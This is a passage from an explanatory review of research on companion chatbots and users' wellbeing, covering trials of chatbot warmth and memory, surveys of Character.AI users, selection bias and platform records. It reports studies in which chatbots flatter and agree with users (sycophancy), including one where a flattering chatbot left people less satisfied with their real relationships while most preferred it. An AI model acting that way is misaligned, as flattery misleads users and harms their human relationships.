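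Most of the results compare the two warmer settings, averaged together, with the two colder ones. On 100-point scales, people rated the warmer chatbots 7 points more likeable and 5 points more engaging, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people came to find the colder chatbots more engaging. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train models on preferences from single conversations, when a friendly manner is most appealing.

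The average also doesn't show that people liked the moderately warm setting of 0.5 best and became most attached to it, while the warmest setting put some of them off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would sit at about 0.3 on this scale, fairly close to 0.5. A company with such a model would learn more from the difference between 0 and 0.5 than from the difference between warm and cold.

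### Attachment and the goodbye test

People became more attached to the warmer chatbots even as the chatbots' appeal faded. Separation distress, the researchers' term for sadness when each week's conversations ended, was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with a warmer chatbot and rose faster over the month. People also felt more understood by the warmer chatbots and more connected to them, by about 10 points, but this feeling weakened over time.

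At the end of the month, people with a warmer chatbot also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek company or support from AI in future, after adjustment for their answers at the start. They placed the chatbot 14 points further along a scale from tool to friend. On average, though, people in the trial still saw it as more of a tool than a friend.

Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour because people may give the answers they think researchers want. They told participants that the servers were about to shut down and offered them a last chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Pay for the session was fixed, so staying took extra time for no extra money, but 44% stayed. Their separation distress averaged 66 points, compared with 36 among people who left, which suggests that the test captures some attachment.

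People might say goodbye to a chatbot out of affection, politeness or curiosity, and the researchers could not have told these apart without the follow-up question. The warmer chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones on average, because many people said goodbye to the coldest. Kirk and colleagues suspect that these people were curious how such a businesslike system would respond. About 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

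In a separate study, the team gave 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool a single session with the chatbot, and 28% said goodbye. The higher rate after a month fits with attachment building through use. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of daily conversations, so those willing to commit to the month may have been keener on chatbots from the start.

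### Wellbeing after a month

Despite this attachment, a warmer chatbot had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. The confidence intervals largely rule out an average harm or benefit much larger than 0.1 SD. This is a fairly precise result for warmth in the general population, but it does not show that chatbots are harmless, because the people with colder chatbots were also talking to AI every day.

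The subject of the conversations made more difference than the chatbot's warmth. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.09 SD worse (interval 0.02 to 0.17) than people who debated politics. This gap is small, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 46th. The personal group also relied on the chatbot more, by about 9 points, and were 7 points more likely to want AI company in future.

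A difference between the political and personal groups could mean that the personal conversations were bad for people or that the political ones were good for them. As a baseline, Kirk and colleagues used participants in the single-session study, who filled in the same questionnaires a month after their one conversation. People who had debated politics for a month had emotional health 0.16 SD better than this baseline, while people who had discussed personal matters were no different from it. The researchers therefore suggest that personal conversations take the place of something better rather than cause direct harm.

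This interpretation depends on the weakest comparison in the study. People who volunteer for a month of daily conversations may still differ from people who volunteer for one session, even after adjusting for wellbeing at the start. The apparent effects of a month of politics (+0.16 SD) and a month of personal matters (−0.01 SD) also differ by 0.17 SD, almost twice the 0.09 SD in the randomised comparison. This implies that, in the single-session study, people who discussed politics ended about 0.08 SD worse than people who discussed personal matters. One conversation a month earlier is unlikely to have caused that. Chance is a better explanation, in which case chance also inflated the apparent benefit of politics.

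The political conversations were unusual because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue in favour of a policy, and few people regularly debate planning rules or hospital reform with an AI system. The randomised result supports only the claim that, over four weeks, personal conversations were slightly worse for emotional health than structured political debate. A trial would need a group randomly assigned to have no conversations to show whether personal conversations were worse than none.

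### One extra person in 20

Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of dependency in people whose separation distress rose while their liking for the chatbot fell. They estimated whether each person's distress rose or fell over the four weekly ratings, and whether liking rose or fell over the daily ones, which gave four profiles:

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
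| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The idea that the 23.4% may be becoming dependent comes from research on addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

However, the classification uses only the direction of each trend, and four weekly answers to one question give a very rough idea of direction. If someone rates their sadness at 30, 34, 28 and 33 out of 100, the best-fitting line rises by 0.3 points a week. If the last answer were 31 instead, the line would fall by 0.3 points a week. For a person whose liking dipped slightly, a two-point difference in one answer could determine whether they count as developing a dependency.

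Kirk and colleagues reduced this noise with a model that pulls each person's trend towards the average for all participants. This makes extreme trends less common, but because distress rose on average, the model also tends to place people with ambiguous answers among those whose distress rose. Participants also gave their final weekly rating when they were about to lose the chatbot, which may have made them feel sadder about losing it.

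The dependency profile, in which distress rises and liking falls, fit 23.4% of participants, which is fewer than expected if the two changes were unrelated. Across the table, distress rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 42.5%, so unrelated changes would have put 0.682 × 0.425, or 29%, in the profile. The actual figure is lower because liking and distress usually moved in the same direction. The 23.4% is therefore no reason to think there is a distinct group of people whose wanting no longer matches their liking.

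The comparison between chatbots is better evidence, because noise in the classification affects people with warm and cold chatbots alike. The researchers express it as a number needed to harm, which epidemiologists use for the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share with the profile in the warmer group − share in the colder group)

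The reported odds ratio of 1.32 implies shares of about 26% and 21%, a difference of 5 percentage points, or one extra person in 20. Another version of the analysis gives one in 23. Both estimates are imprecise, since the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly one extra person in 11 to one in 150.

Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests here, which check only for an increase in the profile. If the result is in the expected direction, a one-sided test gives half the p-value of the usual two-sided test. With a two-sided test, the result for warmth would still be significant (p = 0.024 instead of 0.012), but the result for personal rather than political conversations, one extra person in 28, would not, because its p-value would rise from 0.037 to 0.074. The largest difference, one extra person in 12, was between a warm chatbot for personal matters and a cold one for politics,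 and it would easily pass a two-sided test.

Even a reliable increase in the number of people who fit the profile would not show an increase in clinical harm, because people could fit it without losing sleep, neglecting friends or trying and failing to stop. A person who became slightly bored with the chatbot over the month and slightly sorry that the study was ending would qualify. Doctors normally calculate a number needed to harm for events such as strokes, but here the "harm" is a small effect in a worrying direction that a warmer chatbot may have had. That possibility is a good reason to run a longer trial with measures of compulsive use, but the figure can't be multiplied by a product's user base to estimate how many people the product has made dependent.

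### Memory and personal details

Companion products usually remember their users. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100, but did not change how much people liked it or how they were doing after a month.

The trial in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) focused on personalisation. The Google DeepMind team asked 992 people to talk to an AI system about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained friendships. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. The second group's chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events. The third group's chatbot started afresh each day. Everyone filled in the questionnaire, so answering personal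 questions could not explain a difference between the groups.

Repeated conversations appeared to matter more than personalisation. Over the five days, people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mostly in similar ways across the three groups. Personalisation did influence how people shared information and responded to advice, but the effects depended on whether the chatbot used past conversations or the questionnaire. A company therefore can't assume that a chatbot with a memory will affect people in the same way as one with a user profile.

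Akbulut and colleagues randomised only the kind of personalisation, though. They had no group that talked to the chatbot just once, so the changes they attribute to repeated exposure are before-and-after changes. The topic also changed each day, and someone might feel closer to a chatbot after discussing a damaged friendship than after discussing boundaries, regardless of the order.

The trial was better suited to finding large, immediate effects than gradual harm. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended with about 330. They also excluded anyone who missed a daily session. They mainly studied closeness, reliance, disclosure and regret, so the trial does not show whether a chatbot that remembers its users makes them lonelier over several months.

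### A chatbot that agrees with its users

Warmer chatbots tend to be more sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users too much. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% at a very cold setting to 89% at a very warm one. These settings went slightly beyond those in the trial, but some of the apparent effects of warmth in the trial may still have come from the model agreeing with users.

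In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared three chatbots that had identical instructions on tone and style but responded differently to the user's opinions. The flattering chatbot affirmed those opinions, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned them. The trial had 1,364 participants in the United States. One group had no chatbot, and the others discussed matters such as relationships, careers and habits with their assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks.

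People with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one. They averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale of satisfaction with real-world interactions, against 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. The gap is the same as if 19 in every 100 people had lowered their answer by one point. With about 340 people in each group, the confidence interval would run from roughly 0.05 to 0.35 SD. Ibrahim and colleagues registered this measure in advance, but as exploratory rather than as a main hypothesis, so the result needs repeating.

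The trial found no sign that the flattering chatbot reduced the time people spent with others (a difference of 0.03 SD, well within chance error). People kept much the same friends but enjoyed their time together less. This harm is different from displacement, and a study that measured only social contact would have missed it.

One explanation is that a chatbot that is always understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the flattering chatbot. In a mediation analysis, this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The analysis has the same weakness as the mediation model for Replika, because the researchers could randomly assign flattery but not the feeling of being understood. Someone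 who had a disappointing month with friends might report both a narrower gap and lower satisfaction.

A shorter experiment by the same team gives the explanation some independent support. After a single conversation about a personal problem, 592 people imagined discussing the problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18 SD). They were also more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD). If people act on that feeling, they could eventually spend less time with others too, but three weeks may be too short to see this.

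A rival explanation is that a chatbot that always takes the user's side makes friends and relatives look worse. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with another 1,099 people, who discussed interpersonal conflicts. One conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. This result weakens the rival explanation but does not rule it out, since resentment might take several conversations to build up.

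The difference in satisfaction is also a difference between two chatbots. The flattering chatbot may have made people less satisfied than they would have been without AI, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfied, perhaps by helping them see a quarrel from both sides. Telling which happened requires comparing each chatbot's users with the group that had no chatbot. The distinction matters to a regulator because the flattering chatbot harms its users in the first case, but only fails to help them as much as it could in the second.

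The direct comparison is the relevant one for a company choosing between the two designs, and users' preferences would be a poor guide to its result. In a further experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose which to continue with, and 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to value objective advice.

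## Surveys of existing users and the problem of selection

Researchers decide who gets a chatbot in a trial, but outside trials people decide for themselves whether to start, how much to use it and when to stop. Surveys of existing users can therefore reach people whom trials rarely recruit, such as those who have talked to the same companion every night for two years. But selection is a problem because lonely people and contented people may make these decisions differently.

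### How selection can produce either result

Imagine a town of 1,000 adults, 300 of them lonely, and a chatbot that has no effect on anyone's loneliness. 150 of the lonely adults try it, hoping for company, and 100 of the other 700 adults try it too. Over the next six months, 120 of the 150 lonely users give up because they are still lonely. Only 10 of the other 100 users give up, because they never expected much from it.

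| | People | Lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried the chatbot | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Never tried it | 750 | 150 | 20% |
| Still use it after six months | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| Don't use it after six months | 880 | 270 | 31% |

A researcher who compares people who tried the chatbot with people who never did will find that loneliness is three times as common among those who tried it. A second researcher surveys the town six months later, compares current users with everyone else, and finds that users are less lonely. The first might report that chatbots isolate people and the second that they relieve loneliness, and both would be wrong.

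Nonresponse can distort the results further. If half of the 30 lonely people who still use the chatbot ignore the survey, only 15 of the 105 users who reply, or 14%, will be lonely.

Users differ from non-users in several ways. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* describes a survey of 427 people aged 60 to 89, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. Among these users, 18% had no more than a primary education, compared with 31% of the non-users. If better-educated older people are less lonely for other reasons, this difference would make chatbots look more helpful than they are. Any tendency of lonely people to seek out chatbots would have the opposite effect.

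Researchers can compare users and non-users of the same age, education and income. They would also like to compare people who were equally lonely before the users started, but a survey of current users usually measures loneliness only once, after months or years of use. By then the chatbot may have changed how lonely users are.

### Asking users whether the chatbot helped

A survey can ask users what the chatbot has done for them instead of comparing groups. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples and colleagues, 2024) did this with students who used Replika. Zhang and colleagues cite it among studies suggesting that AI companions can reduce loneliness and provide emotional support. A student's account of how an app kept them safe deserves to be taken seriously, and such testimony can show that a benefit is possible, but it is a poor guide to how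 many people an app helps or harms.

One reason is that users, like Ruth, can't see how they would have fared without the chatbot. The other is that the survey reaches only those who stayed. Suppose that 1,000 students try a companion app, which helps 400 of them, makes no difference to 400 and harms 200. A year later, 300 of the students it helped still use it, along with 160 of those it didn't affect and 20 of those it harmed. Even if all 480 remaining users answer, and all of them judge the app's effect correctly, the survey will be badly wrong about the people who tried it:

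helped: 300 ÷ 480 = 63% (true share of everyone who tried it: 40%)

harmed: 20 ÷ 480 = 4% (true share: 20%)

People helped by the app outnumber those harmed by two to one among everyone who tried it, but by fifteen to one among current users.

The wording of the question matters too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, asked Character.AI users how chatbots had positively affected their lives, and then how chatbots had negatively affected them. Each question presumes an effect, although some users replied that there was none. One said that chatbots had made them better at awkward social situations. Another wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore". Others described staying up until two in the morning, or refreshing the page repeatedly during an outage. A researcher could use these answers to choose outcomes for a trial, such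 as sleep and time with a partner, but not to count how many people chatbots had helped or harmed.

### Heavy use and companionship on Character.AI

The same survey also measured wellbeing, which allows comparisons between different kinds of user. Its 1,131 participants lived in the United States and had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. The survey therefore missed anyone who had tried the site and left within weeks, and it had no group of non-users.

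The researchers first released their results in 2025 as *The Rise of AI Companions: How Human-Chatbot Relationships Influence Well-Being*, which is unrelated to the Elon poll with a similar title. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who used the chatbots more intensely reported higher wellbeing, by 0.26 points for each unit of intensity, but people who gave companionship as their main reason for using them averaged 0.47 points lower than others. The spread of answers to the six questions implies that this gap is about 0.36 SD. Single people also scored 0.47 points lower than people with partners.

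Selection could explain both results. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, by roughly three percentage points per standard deviation of network size. Some of these users therefore probably had lower wellbeing before they started. The intensity scale includes an item on whether people are proud to tell others that they use the chatbots, and people who are content with life may agree more readily than those who are ashamed of needing company.

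The size of the wellbeing gap between people who use chatbots for companionship and those who don't also depends on how researchers identify companionship. Only 11.8% of participants, or about 133 people, named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51.1% described their relationship with one in companionship terms, such as friend or partner. With this broader definition, the gap shrank to 0.32 points.

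One heading in the 2025 manuscript reads, "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being". The coefficients beneath it tell a different story. In a regression, an interaction term shows how much the link between one variable and the outcome changes with another variable. Here the link between intensity and wellbeing was 0.29 for people with other main reasons, and the interaction with companionship was −0.30:

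link between intensity and wellbeing, other users = +0.29

link between intensity and wellbeing, companionship users = 0.29 − 0.30 = −0.01

Among companionship users, the more intense users reported about the same wellbeing as the less intense ones. The gap between companionship users and other users was wider at high intensity because, among the other users, the more intense ones reported higher wellbeing. The interaction between companionship and intensity also disappeared (0.01) when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions.

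The result for self-disclosure, people's willingness to tell a chatbot personal things, fits the researchers' summary better. Its link with wellbeing was −0.31 (0.07 − 0.38) for people who came mainly for companionship and 0.07 for other users. The researchers suggest that confiding in a chatbot that cannot reciprocate may leave people more vulnerable. But unhappy people may also confide more because they have more distress to talk about. In the conversations that some participants donated, emotional distress was the most common subject of deep disclosures.

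### Whether isolated users fare worse

News coverage of the survey focused on isolated people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, especially if they sought companionship. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) suggests that relationships with AI companions may reinforce loneliness, particularly for people with limited networks. The abstract of the 2025 manuscript encourages this reading by stating that companionship use was linked to lower wellbeing particularly among people without strong human support.

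The manuscript's own regression tables do not support the claim. If isolated people fared worse with a companion, the gap in wellbeing between companionship users and others should be larger among people with small networks. The estimates, with network size in SD units, were:

gap at average network size = −0.22 points

interaction between companionship and network size = +0.07

gap when the network is 1 SD smaller than average = −0.22 − 0.07 = −0.29

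gap when the network is 1 SD larger than average = −0.22 + 0.07 = −0.15

The companionship gap is slightly larger among people with small networks, but chance could easily explain the difference. The May 2026 revision gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.14 to 0.28 for the interaction, so the gap could be about half a point wider among people with small networks than among people with large ones, or about a quarter of a point narrower. With the two other measures of companionship, the interaction was close to zero (0.01 and −0.02), and the researchers describe it as negligible. The survey provides no good evidence that isolated users fare worse, but only about 133 people named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, so it could easily have missed a difference that mattered.

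For intensity, the estimate points in the opposite direction from the press account. Intensity was linked to higher wellbeing at every typical network size, and more strongly among people with small networks. The following figures are the wellbeing scores that the model predicts, relative to a person with average intensity and an average network:

| | Low intensity | High intensity | Difference |
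|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.86 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
| Large network | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.26 |

"Low" and "high" here mean one unit below and above average. Zhang and colleagues interpret the interaction by comparing the rows. The benefit of a large network was 1.24 points among people with low intensity and 0.80 among people with high intensity, and they conclude that intense use may undermine the benefits of having many friends. Comparing the columns instead suggests that intense use compensates for having few friends. Both readings describe the same interaction, and a survey taken at one moment can't establish either as an effect.

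The press accounts may have gone wrong by combining separate findings. People with small networks and people who came for companionship both had lower wellbeing, and the two groups overlapped, so isolated companionship users were the worst off. In the terms used for Ruth's invented trial, isolation is a predictor of low wellbeing, but the survey does not show that it is a moderator. A regulator who kept isolated people from using chatbots on this evidence might be taking away something that harms them no more than it harms anyone else, or even does them some good.

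Both headlines also refer to loneliness, which is a smaller error. The survey's outcome was the average response to six statements, only one of which was "I feel lonely".

### The same users a year later

Surveying people twice lets researchers take account of how they were doing at the start. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues began with 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. They analysed the answers with a path model, a set of regression equations in which the outcome of one equation can appear as a cause in the next. For intensity of use, with everything in SD units and personal characteristics such as age and gender taken into account, the main equations were:

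later intensity = 0.42 × earlier intensity

later wellbeing = (0.75 × earlier wellbeing) − (0.08 × later intensity) − (0.03 × earlier intensity)

The last term is the direct link between earlier use and later wellbeing, and its interval (−0.13 to 0.06) includes zero. The model also gives an indirect link, which runs through continued use:

indirect link = 0.42 × −0.08 = −0.03 SD

The corresponding figures for companionship (judged from people's descriptions) and self-disclosure were both −0.02 SD. All three were statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that sustained engagement was associated with lower wellbeing. But the links are tiny. Someone who began the year with intensity 1 SD above average would, by this route, end it about 0.04 points lower on the seven-point wellbeing scale.

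A more serious difficulty is that the −0.08 connects two sets of answers from the same survey. Losing a job during the year could both lower someone's wellbeing and lead them to use the chatbot more, which would make this number negative even if the chatbot had no effect. The 0.42 will be positive anyway, because people tend to keep their habits. Multiplying the two would then produce a negative indirect link even if the chatbot had harmed nobody.

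The direct and indirect links add up to about −0.06 SD. This total is more informative because it relates chatbot use to wellbeing measured later. It could still reflect selection, for example if the most intense users at the start were already in failing relationships that ended later in the year.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the timing mattered by simulating people's chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The association with later wellbeing was negative at every point, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. It was also weaker the closer the simulated use was to use at the first survey. That would happen if recent use did the most damage, or if low wellbeing were driving people to the chatbot.

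Their evidence for displacement has the same weakness. People who used chatbots more intensely spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). The product is again about −0.02 SD. But the researchers asked about time with other people only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. A night-shift worker who talks to Character.AI because they rarely see anyone would fit the pattern without having given up any human company.

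### Who came back

The loss of 63% of participants is a problem for all of these estimates. Most of those lost, 59.5% of the original sample, were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. But the people who returned differed from those who didn't. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional SD of intensity at the start, and about 27% lower for each additional SD of wellbeing. Single people made up 41% of the first sample and 52% of the second.

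Comparing the averages from the two surveys is misleading because the first covered 1,182 people and the second, a year later, covered only 439 of them, who tended to have lower wellbeing from the start. The averages show large apparent declines, from 4.99 to 4.41 for agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" and from 4.50 to 3.82 for "I feel a sense of belonging in my community". A fair comparison would use the starting scores of those 439 people.

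Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for participants who did not return by using a Heckman selection model. They first estimated how likely each person was to return, using their answers to the first survey and the number of tasks they had previously completed on Prolific. They included the number of tasks because it strongly predicted who came back but has no obvious effect on wellbeing. They then added to the wellbeing equations a term that is larger for people whose return was less likely. This term removes the bias if the model correctly describes how returning and wellbeing are related. The data allow only limited checks of that assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain.

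People can also stop using the chatbot but stay in the study, as a quarter of those who returned had done. When the researchers excluded these people instead of counting their use as zero, the indirect link for intensity doubled to −0.06 SD. Someone who quit because they had made friends would strengthen the link between low use and high wellbeing, while someone who quit because the chatbot upset them would weaken it. Asking people why they stopped would help separate these cases.

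### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can deal with another source of selection by surveying the same people three or more times. Suppose Ana talks to a chatbot on five evenings a week and has an average loneliness score of 22, while Ben talks to one on one evening a week and averages 14. Comparing them would suggest that heavy use goes with loneliness, but they may always have differed because of temperament, disability or where they grew up.

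A within-person model compares each of them with their own average instead. If Ana's use rises to seven evenings a week in spring, two above her average, the model tests whether her loneliness in summer is above 22. It does the same for every participant and combines the results:

next deviation in loneliness = (a × current deviation in loneliness) + (b × current deviation in use)

next deviation in use = (c × current deviation in use) + (d × current deviation in loneliness)

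If b is positive, people tend to become lonelier than usual after using the chatbot more than usual. If d is positive, they tend to use it more after feeling lonelier than usual. Ana's temperament affects her average and her individual scores equally, so comparing the two removes its effect. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of a bereavement in spring, which could raise her chatbot use immediately and her loneliness for months afterwards.

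Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to examine whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later chatbot use. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports a time lag of about four months. The results depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

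Both results could be true if the measures capture different experiences. A year of talking to a chatbot might leave someone feeling that nobody really understands them, even though they still belong to the same clubs and have the same people to call. This would fit the distinction Maes and colleagues draw between emotional and social loneliness.

The properties of the measures could also produce this pattern. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable. When it is the outcome, its scores change little, so a real effect of chatbot use is easy to miss. When it is the predictor, stability can help, because the changes that do occur are less likely to be noise. A single question can work better as the outcome, because it can pick up a fairly quick change in how people feel. But if it is the predictor and half of the variation around Ana's average comes from whether she answered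 on a good or a bad day, the estimated link from loneliness to later chatbot use will be about half its true size.

The two measures also may not disagree, since one estimate can be significant and another not even when the two are fairly close. Testing the difference between them would help show whether they do. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. Their study is still better evidence of direction than a single survey, and it supports the idea that some of the loneliness among chatbot users came before their chatbot use.

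The interval between surveys can matter as much as the measure. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) surveyed 753 Finnish adults six times. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual at the same survey, and the results suggested that each affected the other. But neither predicted the other six or twelve months later. Effects that build up and fade within weeks could produce this pattern, as could a bad month that temporarily worsened both. If chatbots affect people on a similar timescale, annual surveys will miss most of the effects, and researchers will need to survey people every week or two.

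### User profiles are not subgroup effects

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and sorted them into seven profiles, rather than looking for an average relationship across all users. People in some profiles seemed to have gained social confidence, while those in others seemed at risk of further isolation. The researchers conclude that the same chatbot may help or harm depending on the user's characteristics, and that using a single approach for all users may be ethically problematic.

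The researchers used cluster analysis, which groups people whose answers are similar. In a common version, the researcher chooses the number of groups, and a computer places a centre for each at random among the answers. It assigns every person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats these steps until nobody changes group. Latent profile analysis, a related method, treats the groups as hidden and calculates each person's probability of belonging to each one. Both methods can divide people into distinct types even if people differ only by degree, so another sample might produce a different number of profiles.

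Even if the seven types are real, a profile is not a subgroup effect, because it does not show what the chatbot did to the people in it. Take two invented profiles, with loneliness on the 8-to-32 scale:

| Profile | Loneliness with the chatbot | Loneliness without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated users | 26 | 28 | −2 |
| Sociable users | 15 | 14 | +1 |

A survey of users gives only the first column of scores. From that column alone, a reader would probably conclude that the chatbot harms the isolated users and helps the sociable ones, when it does the reverse.

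Using a chatbot may also affect which profile a person falls into. Suppose a sociable student becomes absorbed in a companion chatbot, stops seeing friends and is then surveyed. The researchers may classify the student as an isolated user and mistake the harm the chatbot did for a trait of isolated people. To avoid this, researchers have to build profiles only from answers people gave before they started using the chatbot. A company that wanted to warn vulnerable new users would need such profiles anyway, since it can't yet know how those users will behave.

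The statistical model that accompanies the profiles has similar limits. It explains about half of the variation in loneliness among the 404 users, using neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), network size and problematic use. Amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism and network size may only predict loneliness, so the model can explain much of the variation without identifying anyone the chatbot affects. Problematic use is harder to interpret, because compulsive use might cause loneliness or be a response to it.

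### People who choose a chatbot

Random assignment removes selection, but trials that assign people a chatbot include many who would never have chosen one. If the effect differs between those who would choose it and those who would not, the average from such a trial may be wrong for actual users. Suppose that 20% of the adults in a trial would have sought out a companion by themselves, and that it raises their wellbeing by 0.20 SD. The other 80% find the daily conversations a chore that takes up their evenings, and lose 0.10 SD:

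(0.20 × 0.20) + (0.80 × −0.10) = 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04 SD

The trial's estimate of a small average harm from assigning people the chatbot would be correct. But a regulator who banned it on that basis would take it away from the people it helps, because the others weren't using it. A trial could also make the chatbot look safer than it is if most participants are indifferent to it and the people who badly want a companion are the most likely to neglect their friends for it.

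There is some evidence that choice matters. In recent research on emotional support, only people who had chosen AI rated its support above support from a human. They may have known what suited them and so got more from it. Alternatively, they may have expected to like it or wanted to feel that they had chosen well. Their ratings also may not match how the support affected them.

How to interpret the increase in loneliness in the French trial depends on whether people who would have chosen a chatbot respond as badly as everyone else. If they do, the result is a reason for concern about existing products. If they respond better, it is mainly a reason not to push chatbots on people who haven't asked for them, as a school or an employer might. The same question applies to the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues.

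However, people who would not choose a companion chatbot now may choose one later. Many people start using AI for something else and come to rely on it for support by accident. A good first experience can then make them more inclined to turn to AI again and less inclined to turn to a person. In the first Character.AI survey, nearly half of those who did not name companionship as their main purpose still described the chatbot in companionship terms. Among the 331 people in the follow-up who kept using chatbots, the number who described them this way rose from 173 to 217 over the year. A trial might itself lead a participant who would not have chosen a companion in the first week to choose one by the fourth.

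Researchers who want to apply a trial's results to existing users should ask participants, before assigning them to a group, whether they already use AI for company and how much they want to. The researchers can then estimate the effect separately for people who wanted a companion.

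## Platform records and rare severe harms

Companies that run chatbots already have people who want a companion among their users, so they don't need to recruit them. Their records cover every conversation, including those of people who would never answer a survey. The records also cover so many people that even an outcome affecting one user in 10,000, such as a psychotic episode or a suicide attempt, will have happened to many of them. A trial could easily miss such an outcome.

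### What companies can see

A company knows what each user wrote, what the chatbot replied, which version of the model was running and how use changed over months. It can also release a new version to randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. Outside researchers usually depend on what users are willing to share. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how companion chatbots respond to distress. They started with 553 conversations donated by Replika and Character.AI users and kept only 145 after removing very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's own life. Users chose which conversations to donate, and few would donate the ones they were most ashamed of.

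Outsiders can also test a product by posing as users. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, but the testers said some of the accounts had been linked long enough. Such a test can show that a safeguard fails, but not how many teenagers need it or what happens to them.

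Otherwise, the public learns only what companies choose to publish. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data on how often people use ChatGPT and for what, which is a poor guide to their wellbeing. According to the company's first report on teenagers, which Geo News covered in October 2026, they used ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and less than 2% used it for over three hours without a break. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers, since 2% on a given day would be far more worrying than 2% over a year.

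OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. The company could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random share of users.

Even complete logs leave out most of a user's life. If someone stopped opening ChatGPT, OpenAI's records would look the same whether she had made friends at a choir, switched to Replika or gone into hospital. The records also don't measure how lonely she was before her first message. To learn about severe outcomes, researchers would have to link chatbot records to hospital or death records, which would require users' consent or legal authority.

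### Three million conversations

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by a team at OpenAI and MIT, is the most detailed public study of emotional use in ChatGPT's records. The team analysed more than three million conversations using a language model as a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier answered up to 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. Nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the classifier's answers.

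They focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and followed them from then on. They compared these "power users" with a random sample of voice users.

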